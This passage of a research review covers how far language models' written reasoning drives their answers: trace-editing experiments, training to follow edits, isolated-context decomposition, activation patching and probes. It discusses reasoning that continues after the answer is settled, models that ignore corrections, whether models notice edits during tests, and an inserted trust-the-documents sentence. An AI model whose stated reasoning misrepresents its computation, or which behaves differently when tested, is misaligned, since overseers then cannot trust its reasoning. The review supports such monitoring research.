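The averages hide large changes in both directions. On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 32B improved from 50 to 76 percent, so the missing explanation seems to have mattered for that model. Qwen3-235B dropped from 10 to 1 percent on the same benchmark, while its accuracy fell from 40 to 0 percent. Unreadable replies are a more likely cause than the model keeping its original verdicts, because it would have to identify the right verdict to avoid it every time. On RiceChem, Qwen3-235B improved from 70 to 86 percent.

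### Training models to follow edits

The researchers also fine-tuned two models with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from pairs of replies. For each edited structure, one reply gave the answer that the edit implies, and the other kept the original answer. Training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other one, compared with the model's starting point:

```
loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(P(follow) / P(ignore)) − log(P₀(follow) / P₀(ignore))])

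σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here P is the model's current probability of a reply and P₀ is its probability before training. At the start, the two ratios are equal and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose the model is initially four times as likely to ignore an edit as to follow it, and training reverses those odds. The odds of following the edit have then grown by a factor of 16, and the loss falls to about 0.56.

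The table shows agreement both before and after editing.

| Model and benchmark | Standard prompt | Strongest instructions | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 52% | 63% | 73% |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 19% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 27% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 26% | 35% | 29% |
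| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 17% | 9% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 22% | 25% | 34% |

Preference training raised seven of the eight scores, though by only 6 points on average. Accuracy rose by about 18 points on average, even though the training pairs rewarded following the edits. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice with the tasks and their formats. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same benchmarks, without edited structures, would have measured how much of the benefit came from practice.

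Qwen-3 8B's result on AVeriTeC is the clearest warning against looking only at unedited replies. After training, its accuracy rose from 63 to 92 percent and its agreement with its own checklists from 72 to 93 percent, yet the share of cases where its answer matched the checklist both before and after editing stayed below a third. A developer who saw only the unedited replies would have found an accurate, consistent model that appeared easy to steer. Llama's gain on CRUXEval is less certain than the table suggests, because its score varied by about 14 points between training runs, mostly due to formatting problems.

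Other methods more directly reward answers that depend on the trace. *Counterfactual Sensitivity for Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes training that corrupts a reasoning trace and penalises the model if it still gives its original answer. On arithmetic, logic and planning tasks, this raised the paper's measure of sensitivity by up to 70 points compared with standard fine-tuning and with training that supervises individual steps. But the penalty only discourages the old answer and doesn't specify the new one, as the preference pairs do. In the apple problem from earlier, where an edited line implies 11, a model that answered 14 would avoid the penalty without following the edit. *CRoS* (2026) also tries to build dependence on the trace into the reward for reinforcement learning.

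### Letting a tool apply the rule

In the next experiment, the model no longer gave the final answer itself. After the checklist, it had to write a tool call such as this:

```
TOOL: calculate_score
ARGS: {"rubric": [True, True, True, True, True, True, False, False]}
```

An ordinary program counted the True entries, and its result became the answer. For TabFact, the model had to pass on its query word for word, and for CRUXEval, the whole trace. The gap between the two scores fell below 3 points in most cases. It stayed large for small models on RiceChem (26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B), apparently because they had trouble turning a checklist into a correct list.

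The tool experiment covers eight models, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment's starting gaps on AVeriTeC do not match the main results. For Qwen-3 8B, the gap without the tool is 63 points in the text and 41 in the main table. For Qwen-3 1.7B, it is 62 in the text and 17 in the table. This discrepancy affects the reported reductions but not the small gaps that remained with the tool.

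Somov and colleagues argue that, in general, much of the apparent unfaithfulness arose because the rule was difficult to apply, and that the tool removed this difficulty. For CRUXEval, they argue that capable models had bypassed the trace and that the tool call prevented this.

The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model uses the edited structure in a share u of cases and applies the rule correctly in a share c of those. Ignoring lucky matches, its agreement after editing is u × c, so 60 percent agreement could mean that it always uses the structure but often miscounts, or that it counts perfectly but often ignores the structure. The tool makes c equal to 1, but it also changes the model's task from giving a grade to copying a list, which may change u.

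When the tool computes the answer, the score measures only whether the model copied the structure into the call. The researchers' own formulas reduce to this check. A model could copy eight entries perfectly without understanding how any of them affects the grade. High agreement with the tool is therefore evidence that the combined system follows edits, but only weak evidence that the model reasons from them.

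On RiceChem, agreement was almost as low before editing as after, so counting errors could account for much of the failure. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B's agreement fell from 74 to 17 percent. Difficulty with the rule would not explain such a large fall, since the rule was the same both times. A direct test would give the model the edited structure without the original question. If the model then got the right result, that would show it can apply the rule, and its failures with the question in view would have to come from using the question instead of the edited structure.

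Copying is a concern in other experiments too. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced the written reasoning of a model that navigates from images, and the model's navigation score fell from 72.1 to 11.8 percent. The model might only have copied phrases such as "turn right", so the researchers designed a second edit that kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only its conclusion about direction. A model that only copied the direction from the conclusion would still appear to follow the reasoning.

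Copying may be enough for a developer. A teacher who corrects a rubric needs the grade to change, and a program that adds up the points will change it every time. The controller already has the edited checklist, so it can apply the rule itself without the tool call.

But delegation also passes on every mistake in the structure. With the tool, average accuracy fell from 49 to 28 percent on TabFact, from 59 to 50 percent on AVeriTeC and from 40 to 30 percent on CRUXEval, and it rose by only a point on RiceChem. A model that answers for itself can sometimes get the right verdict from the table even after writing a faulty query, but the program has to follow the query. The solver that Guo and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it needs no intermediate structure from the model.

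### Which tasks and models the test covers

The method needs a known rule that connects the structure to the answer, and a correct structure for every question. Grading by points meets both requirements, but a doctor's diagnostic checklist usually meets neither, because several diagnoses may fit the same findings and a doctor may weigh one finding differently from case to case. If an edit makes a diagnosis only somewhat less likely, there is no single answer the model should give.

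All twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and all are open-weight because the researchers needed full control over the text of the reply. Somov and colleagues also switched off Qwen 3's thinking mode to keep conditions similar across models. After an edit, a model had to answer immediately, without counting the items in writing. A reasoning model allowed to think first might count more accurately, but it might also notice that the edited entry contradicts the student's work and reject it. The results could therefore change in either direction, so they are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

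Some commercial models allow similar tests. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions where the supplied documents were misleading. Accuracy fell only from 63.7 to 61.1 percent with an ordinary chain of thought, but from 78.1 to 28.0 percent with the paper's own reasoning method. The larger drop suggests that answers depend much more on the written steps under that method, although the model may just have followed an instruction, because the inserted sentence combines a false statement with a decision to trust the documents. Editing a rubric entry avoids this problem because the entry contains no instruction.

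Text edits also cannot show how the network uses a step internally. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares text edits with changes to the network's activations on the same questions.

### Answering each step in an isolated context

If a model bypasses a structure because it can still see the question, a controller can hide the question. Gjoreski (2026), in *Causal Chain of Thought*, presents a method called CausalCoT that does this for each step:

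1. It splits the problem into small sub-questions and records which ones depend on the answers to others. The dependencies form a graph without loops.
2. It answers each sub-question in a separate context, which contains only the answers that the sub-question directly depends on.
3. It passes each new answer to the sub-questions that need it, until it reaches the final one.

In the apple problem, one call would receive the numbers 23 and 20 and work out how many apples remain after lunch. A second call would receive that result and the 6 new apples. If someone changes the first result from 3 to 5, the second call should answer 11, because its context contains only 5 and 6 and it cannot redo the subtraction 23 − 20.

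Gjoreski reports that CausalCoT made answers more sensitive to edits than the strongest baseline did, by 12 percentage points on average and by up to 21, while accuracy remained competitive. Some gain in sensitivity is expected, because the method removes the text a model would need to work around an edit. The accuracy result is more informative, since hiding most of the problem could easily have made the answers worse.

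Sensitivity is also a weaker requirement than agreement with a known result if any change in the answer counts. Isolation removes only information in the context, not what the model learned in training. If someone edits the answer to a sub-question about the capital of France to Lyon, a later call may still use Paris.

The method depends on a good graph, because if the controller leaves out a dependency, the model lacks information it needs and no later call can restore it. Isolation would also stop a model from noticing that an earlier answer contradicts the question. That helps a person who edits a step on purpose, but an accidental error would spread in the same way, as it can in Yang and colleagues' recursive models.

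The idea is older than CausalCoT. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, from Anthropic, includes the question of whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model splits this into smaller questions about what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. It answers them either in a single text or, in the version called factored decomposition, separately.

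*CASE* (2026) keeps everything in one context but blocks attention from the original instruction to the answer, so the model can use the instruction only through its reasoning. It also trains the model to give the same answer when the instruction changes but the reasoning doesn't. In the paper's experiments, blocking attention gave better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting the instruction before the model answers.

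As the paper acknowledges, blocking attention to the instruction may not remove its influence on the answer. The network processed the reasoning while it could still attend to the instruction, so the activations for the reasoning may already contain information about it. An edited word could then be surrounded by activations that still reflect the original problem. CausalCoT avoids this because each call starts from text alone.

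### Training the form into the model

A controller can only edit or isolate steps if the model writes them in a form that it can read. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write its reasoning in such a form without being prompted with examples. They call the result a Semi-Structured Reasoning Model. Each step looks like a line of Python, with a name, inputs and outputs, but no interpreter can run it. A simplified trace for a medical risk score might look like this:

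```
analyze_input(patient note)  ->  rules: [age 65 or over, pulse over 100, recent surgery]
get_data(rule 1)             ->  age 71
eval_rule(rule 1)            ->  1
get_data(rule 2)             ->  pulse 88
eval_rule(rule 2)            ->  0
sum_rules([1, 0])            ->  1
```

The model listed three rules and evaluated only two. A short program can find this omission by comparing the number of rules listed with the number of evaluation steps. Leng and colleagues call such checks audits.

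They first fine-tuned the model on examples from Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same two stages to reason in free text. The structured version scored 43.2 percent on medical calculations with rules, compared with 38.4 percent for free text, and 83.6 percent compared with 75.9 percent on calculations with formulas. Over all ten benchmarks, the averages were 59.9 and 59.1 percent. The form therefore had little effect on average accuracy, although the structured version scored 4 points lower on graduate-level science questions. Lee and colleagues found larger losses when they requested a format in the prompt, perhaps because this model had practised reasoning in the form and theirs had not.

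Auditing traces can identify answers that are more likely to be wrong. On the tasks with rules, 14 percent of the checkable traces did not have one evaluation step for each rule. Accuracy was 21 percent for those traces and 47 percent for the rest. A controller could use this signal to trigger another attempt or send the case to a person.

The audits check whether the model followed the prescribed procedure, while the edits by Somov and colleagues test whether its answer depends on the procedure's result. Skipped rules and wrong answers may occur together only because both are more common in difficult cases. A model can also skip a rule and still give the right answer, and reinforcement learning that scores only the answer and the format will reward the flawed trace.

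On the tasks with formulas, the arithmetic in the trace failed the audit 49 percent of the time. Accuracy was 84 percent when the arithmetic failed and 83 percent when it passed. Rounding may explain some of this, because the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance. The model may also have reached its answers without relying on the calculation it wrote. Changing one number in the calculation by more than the tolerance would help tell these explanations apart.

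## Experiments that disturb free-form reasoning

Unlike rubrics, most chains of thought have no scoring rule, so editing one usually has no single correct effect on the answer. Researchers can still corrupt the text and measure whether the answer changes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) disturbed the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one problem, 30 percent of people own at least one television, 24 percent of those own four or more, and the task is to find the share of all people who own at least four. The right answer is 7.2 percent. After the second model changed the 24 to 20,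 the first model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Without any reasoning, the model could answer 82 to 96 percent of the science questions and only 28 percent of the algebra problems, so it probably relied on the reasoning steps when it couldn't find the answer without them.

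### Changing a reasoning model's text partway through

Reasoning models can check and revise their own steps, so they may recover when their reasoning is disturbed. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They changed each model's reasoning at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of its length, deleted everything after the change, and had the same model continue from there eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The experiment produced about 2.9 million continuations.

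The table lists the seven kinds of change and how each affected the length of the reasoning, excluding the inserted text. The medians come from the published results for each model.

| Change | Median change in length | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct next step written by another model | +6% | 0 to +404% |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | −37% | −62 to +331% |
| Random characters in the latest step | +18% | +6 to +502% |
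| Unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | +53 to +665% |
| Wrong next step | +16% | +9 to +390% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +20% | +11 to +392% |
| Opening of reasoning about another topic | +35% | +21 to +441% |

Most models still solved nearly all problems after every kind of change to their reasoning. In one problem, the solver has to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is placed in front of it. When the researchers inserted a paragraph about American history into one model's reasoning, the model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the puzzle.

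Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. The researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps into the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8 percent after one wrong step to 99.1 percent after five, while R1-Qwen-1.5B's fell from 63.4 to 45.6 percent.

Some of these wrong steps may have been harmless. In the published example for the number puzzle, the supposedly wrong step correctly restates that 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number. If many of the generated mistakes were like this, the results overstate how well the models recover from errors.

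Recovery can take a lot of extra text. The Wikipedia paragraphs lengthened the reasoning by 229 percent on average, but two models account for much of that increase, and the average for the other seven is about 110 percent. One of the two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote more than four times as much after every kind of change, even a correct next step, so repairing damage can't explain all of its extra text.

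### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that models often wrote something like "wait" or "let me check" just after a change. They had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3 percent of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. After most changes, this share jumped, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in runs that ended with the right answer.

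Paraphrasing, by contrast, reduced expressions of doubt. Only 6.8 percent of the sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and only 7.6 percent did after the model resumed its own reasoning. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, though it was meant to preserve the content. The researchers think the rewriting removed hesitant phrases, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found no such loss from paraphrasing in a model without reasoning training.

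Other differences could explain part of the loss. The paraphrase replaced all the earlier reasoning, while the other changes affected only the latest step. Some paraphrases also lost content. GPT-5.1 judged 92 to 98 percent of a sample equivalent to the original, depending on the subject. Two of the nine models also wrote far more after a paraphrase, which doesn't fit the idea that they stopped checking.

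A more direct test was to add "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. If paraphrasing hurt performance because it removed doubt, the word should have helped most after a paraphrase. For changes made 10 percent of the way through the reasoning, it raised the share of problems passed by 3.0 points after a paraphrase, 20.5 points after reasoning about another topic, and about 1 point after a wrong step or an invented fact. Adding "Wait" therefore mainly brought models back to the subject. But one word may not be enough to undo a confident style that runs through the whole text.

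### When the damage reaches the answer

The problems in that experiment were easy enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports an experiment on harder ones, in which researchers changed one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model without reasoning training, and had the model continue. The final answer became wrong in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on exam questions from many subjects, and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

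The kind of change differed between these tests, so the researchers also ran the missing combinations and found that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of change. Changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 64.5 percent of cases on hard multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school mathematics. False statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer is right, led to a wrong answer in only 6.5 percent of cases on school mathematics.

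When a model recovers from a bad step, it is hard to tell whether it ignored the step or noticed and corrected it. In the same study, a language model sorted the recovered runs into these two groups, and the share it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on how the researchers worded the instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on nearly every case, but they classed runs as silently ignoring the error more often than the study's main labels did.

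A model might also recover by solving the problem again from the question. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. The models, especially larger ones, still sometimes reached the correct final answer, so solving the problem again from the question cannot be the whole explanation. They may have used correct steps elsewhere in the reasoning, or a restatement of the problem at its beginning.

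The beginning of a model's reasoning seems to matter a great deal. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 open-weight reasoning models with a passage from the same model's reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average. Interruptions at the start, before the model had restated the problem, did the most harm. When the researchers kept the model's first paragraph, average recovery rose above 83.5 percent in all but two models.

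Von Recum and colleagues' models probably did better partly because they read only one sentence on another topic, while Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a chain of thought. The two studies also found different effects of model size. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark average of Li and Goyal's models, 82.6 percent, but recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9 percent and recovered 98.4 percent of the time. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also found that short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more, even though the models it tested could identify the same thoughts as unhelpful when asked directly.

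To recover, models also need a chance to continue reasoning. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason from an altered document, then replaced it with the original and made them answer immediately. The models repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6 to 87.0 percent of cases. On one benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's answers followed the document 24 percent of the time, but 78 percent when it received the same reasoning and document in a new call, with the document last. Input order explained most of such gains in two of the three models tested both ways. Letting the model reason again also corrected most conflicts, but telling it to verify the old reasoning did not. A controller that changes a document halfway through a task should therefore not ask for the answer immediately.

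### Recovery can also block useful edits

A model that returns to its own line of thought is protected from corrupted steps, but it could also ignore a correction. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested were already on the way to the right answer, so the experiments did not test corrections. Their results support the idea that a model could ignore one only by inference.

*Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) reports that reasoning models often ignored correct solutions supplied to them. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes the same problem with inserted hints. The model either ended its reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait" or "But" and returned to its own approach. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote each hint in the model's own style and added questions for it to work through. They also blocked the end-of-reasoning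 marker and a list of words such as "Wait" for the next 200 tokens. In another experiment, such words had helped models escape irrelevant text.

Li and Goyal ran both tests on the same models. For the second, they chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its reasoning with 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's solution. With this help, no model solved more than 9.2 percent of the hard mathematics problems common to all the tested models. On the larger sets chosen separately for each model, the average was 26.7 percent, but 18.6 percent of the supplied passages already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes replaced that answer with a wrong one.

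Some low scores on this test reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance, since a model may accept a good start and still be unable to finish the problem. A single fixed trait also doesn't seem to explain both resisting bad edits and ignoring good ones. Among the ten models with both mathematics scores, the correlation between recovering from distraction and benefiting from help is only about −0.25, and it disappears without one unusual model, LIMO-32B. When Li and Goyal trained two small models with reinforcement learning, recovery improved by 15 to 29 points and the use of help by about 8.

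### Planting an argument for a wrong answer

A planted argument makes the effect of an edit easier to recognise, because it leads to one particular wrong answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built a benchmark of 7,186 such arguments across seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning, and the researchers placed it at the start of the thinking of twelve open-weight models. They counted a model as faithful on a problem only if three things were true:

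- Without the edit, its reasoning, explanation and answer agreed with one another.
- With the edit, they also agreed, or the model identified the specific flaw that made it change its mind.
- The edit changed the conclusion of the model's later reasoning or its answer.

By this standard, 49.7 percent of cases were unfaithful. The faithful share was 73.3 percent for Qwen3-32B and 27.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The faithful share averaged 24 percent for code, 28 percent for mathematics and 70 percent for legal decisions. The most common failure was a break in the argument after the edit, such as when a model switched back to the right answer without mentioning the flaw.

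The third condition also penalises a model for openly correcting a planted error. Suppose the planted argument contains the false step 23 − 20 = 5, and the model replies that the result is 3 and answers 9, as it did originally. Because its reasoning and answer reach the same conclusion as before, the published formula counts the case as unfaithful, even though the model stated exactly why it rejected the edit. A low score can therefore result from hidden or open corrections.

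This may help explain why two findings about training seem to conflict. Han and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning scored 10 to 14 points lower than versions with fine-tuning alone, whereas Li and Goyal found that such training improved recovery. A model that learns to return to its own answer would do better on Li and Goyal's test and worse on Han and colleagues' test.

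*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by counting either response as a pass. In one test, the researchers inserted a step that restated the answer options with every letter shifted by one. A model passed if it adopted the new letters and changed its choice to match, or if it openly corrected the letters and kept its choice. On graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B passed 40 percent of the time when the step looked like ordinary progress and 69 percent when it was phrased as going back to check. All six models showed this difference. Wording that signals a revision seems to make models more likely to address an edit.

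### Whether models notice the edits

If a model could tell that someone had edited its reasoning, it might behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open-weight reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could detect such edits. They altered half of the chains of thought and asked the models which ones had changed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

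Without a warning that edits were possible, the models detected changes to their own reasoning no better than chance. With a warning, they did only slightly better, and the improvement was often not significant. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on science and general knowledge questions were no better than guessing. Models also detected changes in another model's reasoning about as well as in their own, which suggests that they were looking for oddities in the text rather than recognising their own style.

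In a further test, the researchers told the models the type of change and asked where it was. Models located a deleted or paraphrased step in fewer than 10 percent of cases, but an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent.

These results are consistent with von Recum and colleagues' finding that models often objected to inserted text. A model can write that a sentence is wrong or off topic without inferring that someone else put it there, since its own reasoning contains mistakes too. Detection is therefore unlikely to have spoiled many editing experiments on the open-weight models available by May 2026. Napa and colleagues expect leading commercial models to detect more edits, but couldn't test this because they couldn't edit those models' reasoning.

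### Counting only solved problems

Many of these experiments include only problems that the model solved before the edit. This makes a later wrong answer easier to interpret, but it can change the score. For each problem, let C be 1 if the model solved the original version and 0 if it did not. Let A be 1 if the model responds to the edit as it should. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* gives the difference exactly:

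```
score on solved problems − score on all problems = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov(A, C) = average of (A × C) − (average of A) × (average of C)
```

The formula follows from the definition of an average. The score on solved problems is the average of A × C divided by the share of solved problems, P(C = 1). Subtracting the average of A and putting both terms over P(C = 1) gives a fraction whose numerator is the covariance of A and C.

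Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems. It responds correctly to the edit in 36 of those 60 and in 12 of the other 40. Its score is 48 percent on all problems and 60 percent on the solved ones. The covariance between solving a problem and responding correctly to the edit is 0.36 − 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.072. Dividing this by 0.60, the share of problems solved, gives 0.12, the 12-point difference between the two scores.

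The difference can also be negative. For example, the model might follow the edit in only 18 of the 60 solved problems, because it could answer them without the written steps, but in 28 of the 40 unsolved ones. The score would then be 46 percent overall but 30 percent on solved problems.

In the October 2026 paper, GLM-5.3 scored 50.7 percent on all 1,000 arithmetic problems and 58.1 percent on those it had solved, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the gaps of 1.6 and 2.4 could be due to chance. The number of editable operations accounted for about 43 percent of GLM-5.3's gap, because problems with fewer of them were easier both to solve and to answer correctly after the edit.

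However, these researchers changed a value in the problem and presented the new version in a separate prompt, rather than editing the model's own reasoning. A model that can solve the original problem is more likely to solve the edited version, so a positive gap was to be expected. The formula applies to any experiment that keeps only solved problems, but the 7.4-point figure does not apply to experiments that edit a chain of thought.

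Nobody can calculate the correction for the main studies here, because it requires results for the problems they left out. Von Recum and colleagues needed some restriction, since a model cannot recover an answer it never had. But they kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so they tested the 32-billion-parameter models only on problems that a much smaller model could also solve. The larger models' near-perfect recovery may not extend to problems near the limit of a model's ability, where a developer has most reason to intervene.

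Li and Goyal's results give some idea of how much the choice of problems affects recovery. Average recovery in mathematics was 74.9 percent on problems that every model solved in all eight attempts, and about 54 percent on problems chosen separately for each model from those it had solved. Part of that 21-point difference is probably unrelated to the distraction, because a model that solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt even without a distraction.

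## Measurements and steering inside the network

When researchers edit a model's reasoning, the model may use the new text, correct it or go back to the question, and they often can't tell which from the answer alone. With an open-weight model, they can instead leave the text unchanged and copy activations from one run into another, train a small program to predict the answer from the activations, or add a vector to them and see what the model writes next.

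### Copying a step from one run into another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check how the output changes. Suppose the cafeteria in the apple problem starts with 25 apples instead of 23, so the model writes that 5 are left after lunch instead of 3. Researchers copy the activations at that 5 into the original run, at the position of the 3, without changing the text. If the model then answers 11 instead of 9, the copied activations have carried the value 5 into the answer.

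*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, from September 2026, applies this test to questions about invented names. Each fact in the prompt links one name to another, and the model has to follow two to six links, writing down each name it reaches. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers change one fact so that one link leads to a different name. The prompt also contains the facts needed to continue from there, so they can work out the new final answer.
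2. They run the model on the changed prompt and save the activations at the name it writes for that step.
3. They rerun the original prompt and reasoning up to the same step, and substitute the saved activations at one layer.
4. The model continues, and they check whether it gives the predicted answer.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B switched to the predicted answer.

| Change | Switched to the predicted answer |
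|---|---|
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Copy activations for the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Copy activations for the written step | 76.9% |
| Copy the same activations to a random position | 11.3% |
| Copy activations after the model has answered | 0% |

About three-quarters of the written steps therefore carried their content into the answer. The step's position matters too, since the same activations rarely had this effect elsewhere in the text. Copying worked only before layer 20 of 36, which suggests that the name reaches later tokens from the earlier layers.

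The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps, by 20 points on questions with two links and 7 points on those with six. Some of this gap may come from the limits of copying activations. They changed the activations at layer 8, so the original name was still available to later tokens from the layers below. Even copying the fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit, had less effect than editing the text. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), where models judged whether a piece of reasoning was valid, researchers replaced the activations of the final answer at every layer. This reversed more than half of the verdicts, about as many as changing the answer in the text. But similar results were likely, because replacing the activations at every layer is almost the same as changing the word.

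The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Copying changed 54.8 percent of its answers to the predicted answer overall, but the share fell from 68 percent with two links to 30 percent with six. The researchers could use only the runs in which the model had answered correctly in the right format, which left 120 of 250 for this model and 224 for the larger one. The result for long chains therefore probably comes from few questions.

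The tests covered only two small models from the same family, and every question was a lookup among invented names, so the models could not recall the answers from training. In ordinary mathematics, a model may have other ways to reach the answer and depend less on any single step.

### Finding when the answer has settled

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers can save activations at many points in its reasoning and train a probe to predict the model's final answer from them. If the probe succeeds long before the text contains any sign of an answer, the later text may have had little influence on the answer.

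Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared such a probe with two other methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they stopped the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On general knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini could identify the answer only later in the reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

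For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy rose faster than Gemini's by 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. DeepSeek-R1 therefore seems to have worked out the science answers while it wrote, whereas its text on the easier general knowledge questions often continued as if the answer were still open. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on general knowledge and 30 percent on science, with similar accuracy.

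Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. After every sentence, they ended the reasoning, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. Every chain of reasoning has such a sentence by definition, but in gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the change was abrupt.

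Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, depending on the benchmark, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68 percent. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave other answers with high confidence and later dropped them, so this part of the reasoning could change the outcome.

The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the 2025 AIME. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs. When they changed the same share after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95 percent. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. The later text matters less, but corrupting enough of it can still change the answer.

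Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a different measure on nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. Their main tool, the logit lens, applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a probability for every token. They counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. Agreement ranged from 92 percent for one model on knowledge-heavy questions to 4 percent for another on a planning task.

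The researchers sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. In 58.0 percent of these mismatches, the internal probability barely changed while the model kept writing, which they interpret as reasoning that continues after the answer has settled. This interpretation is uncertain because 85 percent of these cases occurred without what they call premature convergence, where the internal signal settles at least two steps before the text gives the answer. Some of the mismatches may come from a signal that stayed low after the answer had appeared in the text.

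Other tests support their interpretation more directly. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that belonged only to this type, accuracy changed by just 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the reasoning was cut off at such a step than at a random one.

The studies disagree about what determines how early an answer settles. Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. But Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Answers to those questions are likely to settle earliest, so leaving them out would make difficulty look less important.

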